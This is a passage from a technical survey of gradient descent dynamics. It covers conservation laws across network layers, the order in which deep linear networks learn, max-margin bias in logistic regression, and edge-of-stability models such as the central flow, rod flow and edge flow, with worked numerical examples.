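| 2 | (3.65, −0.96) | 10.1 | 12.4 | 12.5 |
| 3 | (2.78, 2.32) | 15.0 | 2.34 | 3.08 |
| 4 | (0.24, −0.72) | 0.69 | −0.46 | 2.05 |
| Limit | (−0.91, −1.09) | 0 | −0.36 | 2.03 |

The loss rises thirtyfold before it falls, and gradient descent ends on the other branch of ab = 1, close to the flattest minimum. *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves that this kind of run converges from almost every start if η is at most ⅓ and at most 4/(a_0² + b_0² + 4). The second bound is exactly 0.2 here, and near an unbalanced minimum it is almost twice the classical limit of 2/λ_max. The paper also proves that the final sharpness is at most 2/η. The theorem allows a and b to be vectors, and in one test with ten-dimensional vectors of lengths 18 and 0.09, the distance between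 them shrank from 18 to 0.015.

The quantity in the last column falls at every step, even while the loss rises, because |1 − η²r²| is below 1 whenever η|r| < √2. *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions* (Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues, 2023) proves the same for a product of any number of scalar weights, from a large set of starting points. It also gives a condition under which the sharpness ends near the threshold. If the quantity reaches (2 − δ)/η, with δ at most 0.4, and the loss is then at most δ²/200, the quantity never falls below 2(1 − δ)/η. In the example, the loss was 15 when the quantity crossed 10, which is too large for the theorem to apply, and the quantity ended at 2.03.

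### Balanced layers

The conservation law comes from a symmetry. Doubling a and halving b leaves ab unchanged. Networks with rectified linear units have the same symmetry at every hidden neuron, since max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for c > 0. Let w be the vector of weights coming into a neuron and v the vector of weights going out. Multiplying w by c and dividing v by c does not change the loss. Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives

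w·∇_w f − v·∇_v f = 0

Along the flow, the time derivative of ‖w‖² − ‖v‖² is −2 times the left-hand side, which is zero, so ‖w‖² − ‖v‖² is constant. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) prove this balance law in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* for linear, rectified linear and leaky rectified linear units, including at the kinks. Summing over the neurons of a layer shows that the difference between the squared norms of adjacent weight matrices is also constant. This layer-wise law also holds for convolutional layers.

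Two adjacent linear layers have more symmetry, because inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them leaves their product unchanged. The flow therefore conserves the whole matrix W_hW_hᵀ − W_{h+1}ᵀW_{h+1}, where W_h is the weight matrix of layer h. This explains why layers that start near zero stay balanced, and Elkabetz and Cohen base their curvature bound on this property.

Du and colleagues trained a three-layer network with rectified linear units by gradient descent with a small step. From a small balanced start, the squared norms of the layers were 42.9, 43.8 and 43.7 after 10,000 steps. In another run, the squared norms started at about 10, 1 and 0.1 and ended at 55.5, 45.7 and 45.5. Each grew by about 45, but the gap between the first two layers only grew from about 9 to about 10.

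For gradient descent, the symmetry cancels the terms of order η, and each step changes ‖w‖² − ‖v‖² by exactly

η²(‖∇_w f‖² − ‖∇_v f‖²)

In the product example this equals −η²r²Q. The total drift stays bounded if the gradients are bounded and the squared step sizes have a finite sum. Du and colleagues use decreasing step sizes of this kind to prove that gradient descent from a small random start factorises a low-rank matrix to any chosen accuracy. For rank-one matrices, they prove convergence with a constant step size.

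The corrected loss also explains the drift, because its gradient penalty does change when a doubles and b halves. Ziyin and colleagues show that the correction usually breaks rescaling symmetries, so gradient descent selects a particular scale, but that it preserves rotations and other orthogonal symmetries, such as swapping two hidden neurons.

### Noise, momentum and other optimisers

The loss on every batch has the same rescaling symmetry as the full loss, so the terms of order η also cancel for stochastic gradient descent. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, prove that the expected drift of a conserved quantity is at most a constant times the sum of the squared step sizes if the gradients stay bounded on average. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 50 steps at step sizes from 0.001 to 0.005, and the drift grew in proportion to η², matching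 the bound's scaling. The drift scaled the same way in a transformer trained on film reviews. In an attention layer, the query and key matrices enter only through their product, so they obey a balance law like that of two linear layers.

*An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) shows that noise also gives the drift a direction, which depends on how the total variance of the gradient changes along the symmetry. For the rescaling symmetry, the formula for one step implies that the weights drift towards the scale with the least noise. Suppose the target for ab is 0 or 2 with equal probability, instead of always 1. Each step then multiplies Q by 1 − η²(ab − y)², where y is the target drawn for that step. Even when ab = 1, this factor is 1 − η². With η = 0.1, the average Q halves within 69 steps. It keeps shrinking after the loss has stopped improving, whereas under full-batch gradient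 descent Q stops changing once r reaches zero.

Heavy-ball momentum speeds up the drift. For small steps that cover the same flow time, momentum multiplies the drift of Q in the product example by the same factor as the correction to the flow, which is 19 for β = 0.9. With momentum, the exact conservation laws of the continuous equation involve time and velocity as well as the parameters, and Marcotte and colleagues note that there are generally fewer of them than for gradient flow.

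Weight decay of strength α adds −αx to the flow and makes Q, otherwise constant, decay as Q(0)e^{−2αt}, so the layers become balanced exponentially fast. Adam changes the conservation law because, in a simplified form without averaging, it moves each parameter at constant speed against the sign of its gradient. In the product example, this flow conserves |a| − |b|, and from (4, 0) it ends at a sharpness of 18 instead of the 16.1 reached by gradient flow. For two-layer linear networks with more than one weight per layer, Marcotte and colleagues found no conservation law in their computations.

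Two papers measure the drift in larger experiments. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (2026) tracks the differences between the layers' squared norms and finds that the total drift grows like η^{1.16} as the step size η varies over four orders of magnitude. The one-step formula gives an exponent of 1 at a fixed short flow time and 2 for a fixed small number of steps. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) derives laws for components of current transformers, including gated feed-forward layers and the routing in mixture-of-experts models. In training on ImageNet and on Wikipedia text, the errors in these laws grew with the learning rate, but quantities that the flow does not conserve changed much more.

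### The order in which deep linear networks learn

A deep linear network computes a product of matrices, and people use it as a solvable model of deep learning. Suppose that a two-layer network has to learn a matrix with singular values s_1 > s_2 > …, from inputs whose second-moment matrix is the identity. If the weights start balanced and aligned with the singular vectors, the problem splits into separate products, each with the loss ½(ab − s)² and a = b. With z = ab, the flow is

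dz/dt = 2z(s − z)

Saxe and colleagues solved this equation in 2013. From a small start z_0, a component of final size s reaches half that size at time ln(s/z_0 − 1)/(2s). For z_0 = 0.001, this time is 1.33 if s = 3 and 3.45 if s = 1. The network learns larger components first, so the loss falls in stages separated by plateaus.

For this special start, the order is just as easy to prove for gradient descent. The two factors stay equal, and each step gives

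z_{k+1} = z_k(1 + η(s − z_k))²

While z is small, each step multiplies it by about (1 + ηs)², so components with larger s grow faster at every step size. With η = 0.1, the two components pass half their final size at steps 15 and 36, compared with the equivalent of 13.3 and 34.5 steps under the flow. The step size matters more at the end of training. A balanced minimum has sharpness 2s, so a component can settle only if ηs < 1. With η = 0.4, the component with s = 3 still grows first, but it then oscillates indefinitely because the balanced minimum is already the flattest one available.

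For other starts, the approximation theorem implies that gradient descent keeps the flow's order if the step is short enough for the start and the time span. Beneventano and Woodworth note that results for such networks often cover only the flow, very short steps, or gradient descent under assumptions that are hard to interpret.

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, tested the order of learning in a six-layer network that had to learn five singular values. Both gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent learned them from largest to smallest, and noise only made each stage take longer. Their analysis again assumes balanced and aligned weights. It shows that the noise along a component peaks before the network has fully learned that component, then dies out if the labels are exact. The results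 held qualitatively in their experiments without the two assumptions.

### Logistic regression on separable data

Logistic regression fits a linear classifier x by minimising the average of ln(1 + e^{−m_i}), where m_i is the classifier's score on example i, signed so that it is positive when the classification is correct. If some x classifies every example correctly, the loss has no minimum, because it can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches zero. It tends to zero as x grows in many different directions.

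Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction, the one that keeps the nearest examples as far as possible from the boundary. Take a model with weights x_1 and x_2, and two examples with scores m_1 = ½x_1 + 2x_2 and m_2 = ½x_1 − x_2. The max-margin direction is (1, 0), which gives both examples the same score. Late in the flow, the gradient is proportional to the sum of the examples, each weighted by e^{−m_i}, so x_2 settles where 2e^{−m_1} = e^{−m_2}, at x_2 = (ln 2)/3 ≈ 0.23, while x_1 grows like 2 ln t. The loss falls like 4/t, but the angle to the max-margin direction shrinks only like 1/ln t, so halving it takes about the square of the time. Soudry and colleagues prove that the direction generally converges this slowly, and suggest this as a reason to continue training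 after the training error has reached zero.

Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extend the max-margin result to linear networks of any depth and to other losses whose tails fall fast enough. The result fails for heavier tails. They also prove that, for linear classifiers with the exponential loss e^{−m}, the margin converges to its limit at a rate of (ln t)/√t if the step size grows as the gradient vanishes.

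In the example, the curvature at the origin is 0.63, so gradient descent is stable there only for η below 3.2. The table shows a run with η = 20, which is too large for the loss to fall at every step.

| Step | x | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.69 |
| 1 | (5, 5) | 1.29 |
| 2 | (9.6, −4.2) | 1.85 |
| 3 | (14.5, 15.3) | 4.01 |
| 4 | (19.5, 5.3) | 0.0056 |
| 5 | (19.6, 5.2) | 0.0049 |

The second coordinate jumps from side to side, but the first, x_1, grows at every step because both examples push it the same way. Once x_1 is large enough, both examples are classified correctly and the loss is nearly flat. The curvature after step 5 is 0.006, far below the threshold of 0.1, so the oscillation has ended. The five steps cover a flow time of 100, when the flow's loss is still about 0.04. The flow's direction is closer to the max-margin solution, about 2 degrees away compared with 15 for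 gradient descent.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves that on separable data, for every constant step size η, the loss falls at least as fast as a constant times 1/t and the direction of the weights still converges to the max-margin direction. Wu, Bartlett, Telgarsky and Yu proved in 2024 that the loss stops oscillating after a number of steps at most proportional to η, then falls like 1/(ηt), up to logarithmic factors. With a budget of T steps, a step size proportional to T therefore brings the loss down to about 1/T² without momentum, compared with the 1/T guarantee for small constant steps.

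These guarantees depend on the shape of the loss. The logistic gradient is never longer than the longest example, however wrong the classifier is, so overshooting cannot produce ever larger steps. With the exponential loss, the same run with η = 20 goes to (10, 10) and then to (752, −1,474), where one example has a score of −2,572 and the next step has a length on the order of e^{2572}. The 2023 paper proves that gradient descent can diverge in this way under the exponential loss, although gradient flow converges to the max-margin direction for both losses.

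## The edge of stability, where training leaves gradient flow

In logistic regression, long steps stop causing trouble because the loss flattens as the weights grow. In most neural networks the curvature instead rises for much of training, until it reaches the stability threshold 2/η and stops there. Jeremy Cohen and four co-authors documented this in 2021, in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. Lei Wu, Chao Ma and Weinan E had already noticed in 2018 that gradient descent ended at minima with a sharpness close to 2/η, and Jastrzębski and others had conjectured the general pattern in 2020 from experiments with minibatches.

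### Sharpness rises to 2/η and stays there

The basic experiment used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units, 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and full-batch gradient descent. With a step of 2/600, the sharpness rose almost throughout training, which the 2021 team called progressive sharpening, but never reached the threshold of 600. With a step of 0.01, the sharpness reached its threshold of 200 partway through training. The iterates then began to jump back and forth along the Hessian's top eigenvector, each time a little further, as they would on a quadratic. For about 215 steps the jumps were too small to affect the loss noticeably. The loss then spiked, but training did not diverge. The loss kept falling over the long term, with many short rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200, a regime called the edge of stability.

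Two further experiments tested what holds the sharpness there. The first trained with a step size of 2/200 for 6,000 iterations, then cut it to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only when it reached the new threshold. The second ran gradient descent on the second-order expansion of the loss, taken at chosen points during training. Before the edge, this nearly matched gradient descent on the real loss. At the edge, gradient descent on the expansion quickly diverged, while gradient descent on the real loss kept making progress. The second-order expansion therefore explains why the oscillation starts but not why it stays bounded.

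The pattern held for eleven small architectures with two losses each, networks with batch normalisation, a transformer trained on Wikipedia text and deep linear networks. With heavy-ball momentum the sharpness settled at 2(1 + β)/η, and with Nesterov momentum it settled at 2(1 + β)/((1 + 2β)η). These are the stability limits of the two methods on a quadratic.

The sharpness may rise too little to reach the threshold 2/η if the network is wide or shallow, or if the data set is easy. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness often falls near the end of training because the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output shrinks as the predictions become confident. For two classes, this derivative is q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability, so it goes to zero as q approaches 0 or 1. In networks with kinks, the oscillation sometimes begins when the sharpness is slightly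 below 2/η.

### Where the runs leave the flow

The 2021 paper also compared the runs with gradient flow, which was integrated with RK4. Runs with different step sizes had the same sharpness at the same flow time until each reached its own threshold. For many networks, gradient descent at every step size stayed close to the RK4 path until the sharpness along it reached 2/η. This was true of all the small CIFAR-10 networks with smooth components and some of those with kinks. It was also true of three standard CIFAR-10 networks, even though they use rectified linear units, but not of the transformer or the deep linear network.

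Where it holds, the highest sharpness on the flow's path determines how small the steps must be for gradient descent to follow the flow to the end. When a VGG, a standard convolutional network, was trained with batch normalisation on all of CIFAR-10, its sharpness under the flow rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6, so gradient descent could follow the flow only with steps below 0.0009. The flow took 14.91 units of time to reach 99 per cent training accuracy, which would require at least 16,622 such steps. Gradient descent with a step of 0.16 reached the same accuracy in 329 steps.

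Those 329 steps cover 52.6 units of flow time, 3.5 times what the flow needed. Training at the edge makes less progress per unit of flow time, but its steps are almost 180 times as long. Adjusting the step size to stay stable does not help either. On the tanh network, resetting the step size to 1/λ_max as the sharpness rose did worse than keeping it fixed at the initial value of 1/λ_max.

In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) studied how training approaches the edge of stability by varying the learning rate. They trained a two-layer tanh network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 4,096 images, starting from the same weights each time. They used ten optimisers, including stochastic gradient descent, several kinds of momentum and a cascade of two momentum averages, and tried six learning rates in each power of ten from 10⁻⁷ upwards. Every run lasted 200,000 steps, and 338 runs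 did not diverge. They also used a small convolutional network and a small vision transformer as checks.

Lee and Lee plotted the results against the effective learning rate h, which is η times the total weight that the optimiser gives to one gradient over all later steps. For heavy ball h = η/(1 − β), the flow time that one step covers. There were three regimes:

- At low h, the sharpness at the end of the run falls as h grows, and the loss barely improves.
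- At middling h, the final sharpness rises with h, and the loss drops quickly.
- At high h, the final sharpness is proportional to 1/h, with a constant that depends on the optimiser. For heavy ball at β = 0.9, the quadratic gives 38.

In the first two regimes, the curves of all ten optimisers almost coincide. The number of steps is fixed, so h also sets the flow time, which helps explain the agreement. A run with h = 10⁻⁷ covers 0.02 units of flow time, and a run with h = 10⁻³ covers 200. The low-rate runs mostly follow the beginning of the same flow path, and their full histories overlapped when Lee and Lee plotted them against flow time.

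Two measurements were used to find where gradient flow stops describing the runs: the angle between consecutive gradients and the relative size of the flow's first correction. For plain gradient descent, this relative size is half the length of the change in the gradient over one step, divided by the gradient's length. As a run approached its edge of stability, consecutive gradients rapidly fell out of alignment and the correction passed 1 per cent. In the sweep, sharpness rose above its starting value only when the step size h was large enough, which qualifies the claim that sharpening is the general rule.

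### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee explained in 2023 why the oscillation does not grow without limit. Cohen and colleagues, who include Damian, Lee and three of the 2021 team, give a short version of the argument. Write S(x) for the sharpness at x and u for the unit eigenvector that belongs to it. Suppose that the iterate is displaced by a distance p along u from a point x̄ in the middle of the oscillation. Its loss is

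f(x̄ + pu) ≈ f(x̄) + p∇f(x̄)·u + ½p²S(x̄)

The last term depends on x̄ through the sharpness, so it contributes to the gradient that the optimiser computes:

∇f(x̄ + pu) ≈ ∇f(x̄) + pS(x̄)u + ½p²∇S(x̄)

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second points along u and causes the back-and-forth jumps. The third comes from the third derivatives of f, so it is missing from a second-order analysis. A gradient descent step subtracts η times all three, so it includes a gradient descent step on the sharpness with step size ½ηp². Because this step size depends on p², its effect does not cancel as the iterate jumps from side to side, and it is strong only when the oscillation is large.

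A two-parameter loss shows the whole cycle:

f(p, y) = ½yp² − 2y

Here p measures the displacement across a valley and y the position along it. On the valley floor, p = 0, the sharpness is y and the loss is −2y, so going downhill means moving to where the valley is narrower. Gradient flow on the floor raises y at the constant rate of 2. For gradient descent with η = 0.1, the threshold is 20 and the steps are

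p_{k+1} = (1 − 0.1y_k)p_k, y_{k+1} = y_k + 0.2 − 0.05p_k²

| Step | Size of p | y | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 20.0 | −37.5 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 21.8 | −30.4 |
| 14 | 2.25 | 22.2 | 12.0 |
| 20 | 5.10 | 19.1 | 210 |
| 24 | 1.74 | 16.5 | −8.0 |
| 43 | 0.02 | 20.0 | −40.0 |

At first p is small and y keeps rising past 20. When p exceeds 2, the term −0.05p² outweighs the rise of 0.2 and y starts to fall. Once y drops below 20, the jumps shrink and y begins to climb again. Damian, Nichani and Lee call this feedback self-stabilisation.

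On this loss the second swing is larger than the first, because it starts from a smaller p. Higher derivatives can damp the swings. If we add −¼Qp⁴ to the loss, small swings around p² = 4 shrink whenever Q > η/2. The iterates then settle into alternating between p = 2 and p = −2, with y at 20 + 4Q, slightly above the threshold. The average curvature between the two points is still exactly 20. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured a similar pattern in a small transformer. Several Hessian eigenvalues were 5 to 14 per cent above 2/η, but the curvature along the step equalled 2/η.

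*A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) gives a rigorous account of this behaviour near a minimum. When the sharpness passes 2/η, the amplification factor along u passes −1, and a pair of points can appear between which the iterates alternate. Whether this pair attracts the iterates depends on the sign of the first Lyapunov coefficient. In one dimension, the coefficient is positive if 3(f‴)²/f″ > f⁗ at the minimum.

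Gan's theorem covers losses whose minima form a curve or surface, as is often the case for neural networks. It requires that the largest eigenvalue be unique and that the curvature be zero only along the surface. If the coefficient is positive at a minimum x* and the sharpness changes to first order along the surface there, then gradient descent with η exactly 2/λ_max(x*) converges to a minimum from every start close enough to x*. The iterates drift along the surface towards lower sharpness while oscillating across it. For ½(ab − 1)², these conditions hold at every minimum except the balanced ones, where a = b. The theorem is local, so it does not describe a long run at the edge while the loss is still high.

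### The central flow

Individual jumps are hard to predict. When several eigenvalues reach 2/η, the oscillations interact and are often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues therefore model only the average path, and they call the resulting equation the central flow. Averaged over the jumps, p is zero, so the second term of the gradient disappears, but the average of p², written σ², is not zero. With one oscillating direction the average path follows

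dx/dt = −∇f(x) − ½σ²∇S(x)

Cohen and colleagues do not calculate σ² from the oscillation. They use the observation that the sharpness stops at 2/η. By the chain rule it changes at the rate −∇S·∇f − ½σ²‖∇S‖², and setting this to zero gives

σ² = −2∇S·∇f/‖∇S‖²

In the valley example, ∇S = (0, 1) and ∇f = (0, −2) on the floor, so σ² = 4. Inserting σ² into the equation removes the part of −∇f that points along ∇S. The central flow is therefore gradient flow constrained to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. It is ordinary gradient flow inside this region and moves along the boundary when it reaches it.

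When several eigenvalues of H are at 2/η, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ², and the extra term becomes ½∇⟨H, Σ⟩, where ⟨H, Σ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of H and Σ. Σ must keep every eigenvalue of H at or below 2/η, act only in directions whose curvature equals 2/η, and have no negative eigenvalues of its own. These three conditions determine Σ, and finding it requires solving a semidefinite complementarity problem, a type of convex optimisation problem, at every step.

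Calculus applies to the central flow in a way that it doesn't to the oscillating iterates. The loss along the flow falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient that remains after the projection, so it never rises, and it falls no faster than it would under gradient flow from the same point. A larger step size η moves the central flow farther per step, but it also shrinks the region that the flow may visit.

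The iterates lie on the walls of the valley, where the loss is higher. Since the curvature in the oscillating directions is 2/η, their average loss is f(x̄) + tr(Σ)/η. In the valley example this is −40 + 4/0.1 = 0, which is the loss at (2, 20) and (−2, 20), the two points of the steady oscillation.

Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on six architectures, using subsets of CIFAR-10 for the image models and a synthetic sorting task for the sequence models. For a vision transformer with η = 0.01, the top eigenvalue reached 200 around step 2,900 and the second around step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to gradient descent in parameter space throughout, while gradient flow moved far away. The central flow also predicted the variance of the oscillation along each unstable direction and the smoothed loss curve. The earlier gradient-norm correction had failed in this regime.

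Cohen and colleagues note that their derivation is heuristic and covers neither minibatches nor momentum. The central flow's error grows with η, and at very large steps a real run sometimes diverges midway although the central flow never does. Kinks in the network, large spikes and strong higher derivatives also make the flow less accurate, and the last two problems are more common with cross-entropy than with squared error. The simulation needs the top eigenvectors of the Hessian and the gradients of their eigenvalues at each step, so they could run it only on small networks.

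### Rod flow and edge flow

Two later models keep track of the size of the oscillation instead of inferring it from the constraint. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, treat two consecutive iterates as the ends of a rod. Its state is the midpoint x̄ and a matrix Σ, which stands for δδᵀ, where δ is half the difference between the iterates. The difference δ flips its sign at every step, but δδᵀ does not, so a differential equation can follow it. Let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients at the two ends, x̄ + δ and x̄ − δ, and H₊ and H₋ the Hessians there. In flow time, the equations are

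dx̄/dt = −½(g₊ + g₋) − (η/8)(H₊ + H₋)(g₊ + g₋)
dΣ/dt = (η/4)(g₊g₊ᵀ + g₋g₋ᵀ) − (2/η)Σ

To derive them, Regis and Chewi write exact equations for how the midpoint and δδᵀ change over one step, then turn these into differential equations. They add the usual backward-error correction only to the midpoint equation. When the rod has zero length, that equation reduces to the corrected flow of gradient descent, −∇f − ½ηH∇f.

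The threshold now follows from the equations, since on a quadratic with curvature λ and the midpoint at the minimum, Σ grows at the rate ½ηλ² − 2/η, which is positive exactly when λ > 2/η. On ½λx² − ¼Qx⁴ with λ slightly above 2/η, the rod settles at Σ = (λ − 2/η)/Q, which is also the squared amplitude of gradient descent's two-point oscillation. Regis and Chewi report that rod flow matches the central flow's accuracy on neural networks and is more accurate on toy problems.

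Rod flow needs no constraint, but it has a weak point. Its authors designed it for the steady oscillation after the first spikes have died down. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, argues that its equation for the oscillation's size does not capture self-stabilisation when the sharpness first reaches 2/η. His own model has three variables, the centre x̄, a unit vector u for the direction of the oscillation and a positive number p for its size:

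dx̄/dt = −½(∇f(x̄ + pu) + ∇f(x̄ − pu))
du/dt = 2(H − (uᵀHu)I)u
dp/dt = (S(x̄) − 2/η)p

Here H is the Hessian at the centre. The first equation is rod flow's midpoint equation without the correction. The second turns u towards the top eigenvector, and the third makes the oscillation grow above the threshold and shrink below it. If p starts at zero, it stays there and the model reduces to gradient flow, so p must start at a small positive value. This value represents the rounding errors and other disturbances that set off the oscillation in practice.

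In the valley example, edge flow gives dp/dt = (y − 20)p and dy/dt = 2 − ½p². The table compares edge flow's first swing from p = 0.5, y = 20 with that of gradient descent, and with the central flow, which stays at the threshold.

| Model | Highest y | Lowest y | Largest p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 22.2 | 16.5 | 5.1 |
| Edge flow | 21.9 | 18.1 | 4.1 |
| Central flow | 20 | 20 | 2 |

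Edge flow reproduces the overshoot but underestimates its size, while the central flow leaves it out. Marion found the same difference in networks. For a vision transformer with squared error and η = 0.02, edge flow reproduced the loss spikes and the swings in sharpness at the start of the edge regime, and he reports that it tracks gradient descent at least as closely as the earlier models. However, edge flow has only one direction of oscillation, while the central flow's Σ can describe several at once.

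Edge flow also takes less computation than the central flow or rod flow. One step of Marion's discretisation requires two gradients and one Hessian-vector product, about three times the computation of a gradient descent step. The central flow requires computing eigenvectors and solving the complementarity problem, and rod flow requires orthogonalising a low-rank version of Σ at each step. Marion's discretisation can also take steps shorter than η without changing the threshold, because η appears in the third equation as a constant of the model. He used this to study the spikes and found that shorter steps for the centre and a larger starting value of p both reduce them.

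### The edge coupling and three time scales

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, showed that the central flow and a corrected rod flow come from a single function. Litman had introduced this function, the edge coupling, shortly before. It takes two points:

A(x, z) = f(x) + f(z) − ‖x − z‖²/(2η)

Setting the gradient of A in x to zero gives z = x − η∇f(x), and setting its gradient in z to zero gives x = z − η∇f(z). Together, these equations mean that one step of gradient descent takes x to z and the next takes z back to x. The stationary points of A therefore correspond to the fixed points of gradient descent, which are the stationary points of f, and to its two-point oscillations.

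In terms of the midpoint x̄ and the half-difference δ, half the edge coupling is

Ψ(x̄, δ) = ½(f(x̄ + δ) + f(x̄ − δ)) − ‖δ‖²/η

The corrected rod flow moves x̄ down the gradient of Ψ and δ up it. On a quadratic with curvature λ, Ψ depends on δ through ½(λ − 2/η)δ², so the rod lengthens when λ is above 2/η and shortens when λ is below it, at the same rate as in Marion's third equation. This version fixes an error in the original rod flow and follows gradient descent through the start of the edge regime as well.

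For the central flow, Regis and Chewi replace f in Ψ by its second-order expansion around x̄. This gives f(x̄) plus a term linear in Σ, and they choose Σ to make that term as large as possible. Its largest value is zero if every eigenvalue of H is at most 2/η, and infinite otherwise. Minimising over x̄ then means minimising f within the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. Here Σ is a Lagrange multiplier that keeps the path inside this region, whereas in rod flow it is a variable with its own equation.

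The two models also average over different lengths of time. Berthier had identified three time scales earlier in 2026:

1. The iterates change sides at every step.
2. The oscillation's size and the sharpness go through the cycle of self-stabilisation over many steps.
3. The centre drifts slowly.

Rod flow averages over the first, and the central flow over the first two. The valley example confirms this for edge flow, which also averages only over the first. After one full cycle, p returns to its starting value, so its growth rate y − 20 must average to zero. Since y also returns to its starting value, 2 − ½p² must average to zero too. Over a cycle, y and p² therefore average exactly 20 and 4, the values in the central flow.

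### Minibatches and adaptive optimisers

With minibatches, the sharpness does not generally settle at 2/η. In appendices to *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, the tanh network behaved as it did under full-batch training when the batches were large, but smaller batches gave lower sharpness. With cross-entropy and batches of 8, the sharpness fell during most of training. This fits the lower stability limit that Schmid and Murray derive for batches whose curvature varies.

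In another appendix, the team looks for an edge that does not depend on the sharpness. They trained the tanh network with a step size of 0.01 and batches of 32, and estimated how much one more step would change the full training loss on average. The average change was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. With half the batch size or twice the step size it was consistently positive, and with twice the batch size or half the step size it was consistently negative. Training had therefore reached a region where its own step size and batch size were on the border between lowering and raising the loss. This result comes from a single network, but it suggests what a general rule might look like. Andreyev and Beneventano have since extended the edge of stability to minibatch training. It remains unknown whether a differential equation can describe the average path of minibatch training at the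 edge. Cohen and colleagues doubt that one exists for the parameters themselves, though one might for the loss curve.

For adaptive optimisers with full batches, more is known. RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, divides each parameter's step by √ν, where ν is a running average of its squared gradients. Cohen and colleagues start with a simpler version that has a single ν for the whole network and so takes steps of η/√ν. Oscillation now has two effects. It lowers the sharpness, as before, and it makes the gradients larger, which raises ν and shortens the steps. The run settles where

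η/√ν = 2/S(x)

The optimiser therefore takes the longest stable step for its current position without computing the sharpness. At the edge, η affects the path only through σ², the strength of the pull towards lower sharpness. If ν depends only on the current gradient, every step has length η and the iterates bounce about η/2 to either side of the centre, so σ² is about η²/4. A larger η gives a stronger pull, which can slow progress at first but leads to flatter regions where the steps can be longer. To check this, Cohen and colleagues simulated the flow without the pull, which reduced the loss more slowly over a long run.

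Full RMSProp has one step size per parameter. The values of ν usually settle to a level that depends only on the current parameters. Let P be the diagonal matrix of inverse step sizes, √ν/η. At that level, P minimises

tr(P) + ∇fᵀP^{−1}∇f/η²

among all diagonal matrices for which 2P − H has no negative eigenvalues. The condition keeps the method stable, and the first term makes the steps as long as stability allows. The second term is the speed at which the loss falls, divided by η², so minimising it works against the optimiser, but the term fades as η grows. Without it, and without the restriction to diagonal matrices, P would be ½H on a convex loss, and the step would point in the same direction as Newton's. RMSProp therefore uses curvature information even though it computes only gradients. Unlike gradient descent, it reaches the edge even on a quadratic, because ν shrinks along with the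 gradient.

The central flow was somewhat less accurate for RMSProp than for gradient descent. Regis and Chewi have since used the edge coupling to derive central and rod flows for heavy ball and Adam, and tested these flows on several architectures. For AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay, on a fully connected network with η = 10⁻⁵, both flows stayed closer to the iterates than a flow without oscillation did.

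### Why the sharpness rises

All of these models take progressive sharpening as given. The central flow computes the local rate at which gradient flow would raise the sharpness and cancels that increase. The other two models need the same increase to bring the sharpness back to 2/η after each swing. If the sharpness never reaches 2/η, all three models reduce to gradient flow or a corrected version of it.

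The cause of the rise in sharpness is unknown. The 2021 team removed the effect of instability by training with RK4 and found that sharpness rose more in narrow networks than in wide ones, more in deep networks than in shallow ones, and more with larger data sets. The result for width agrees with theory. In a suitable parametrisation, the Hessian of an infinitely wide network hardly changes during training, so no sharpening can occur. Lee and Lee add that the rise before the edge is the same for all ten optimisers at matched flow time but has a different shape in each architecture, which suggests that it comes from the network and the data. Gan lists the cause of the rise as an open question, along with why the minima of practical networks seem to have the positive Lyapunov coefficient that keeps the oscillation bounded.
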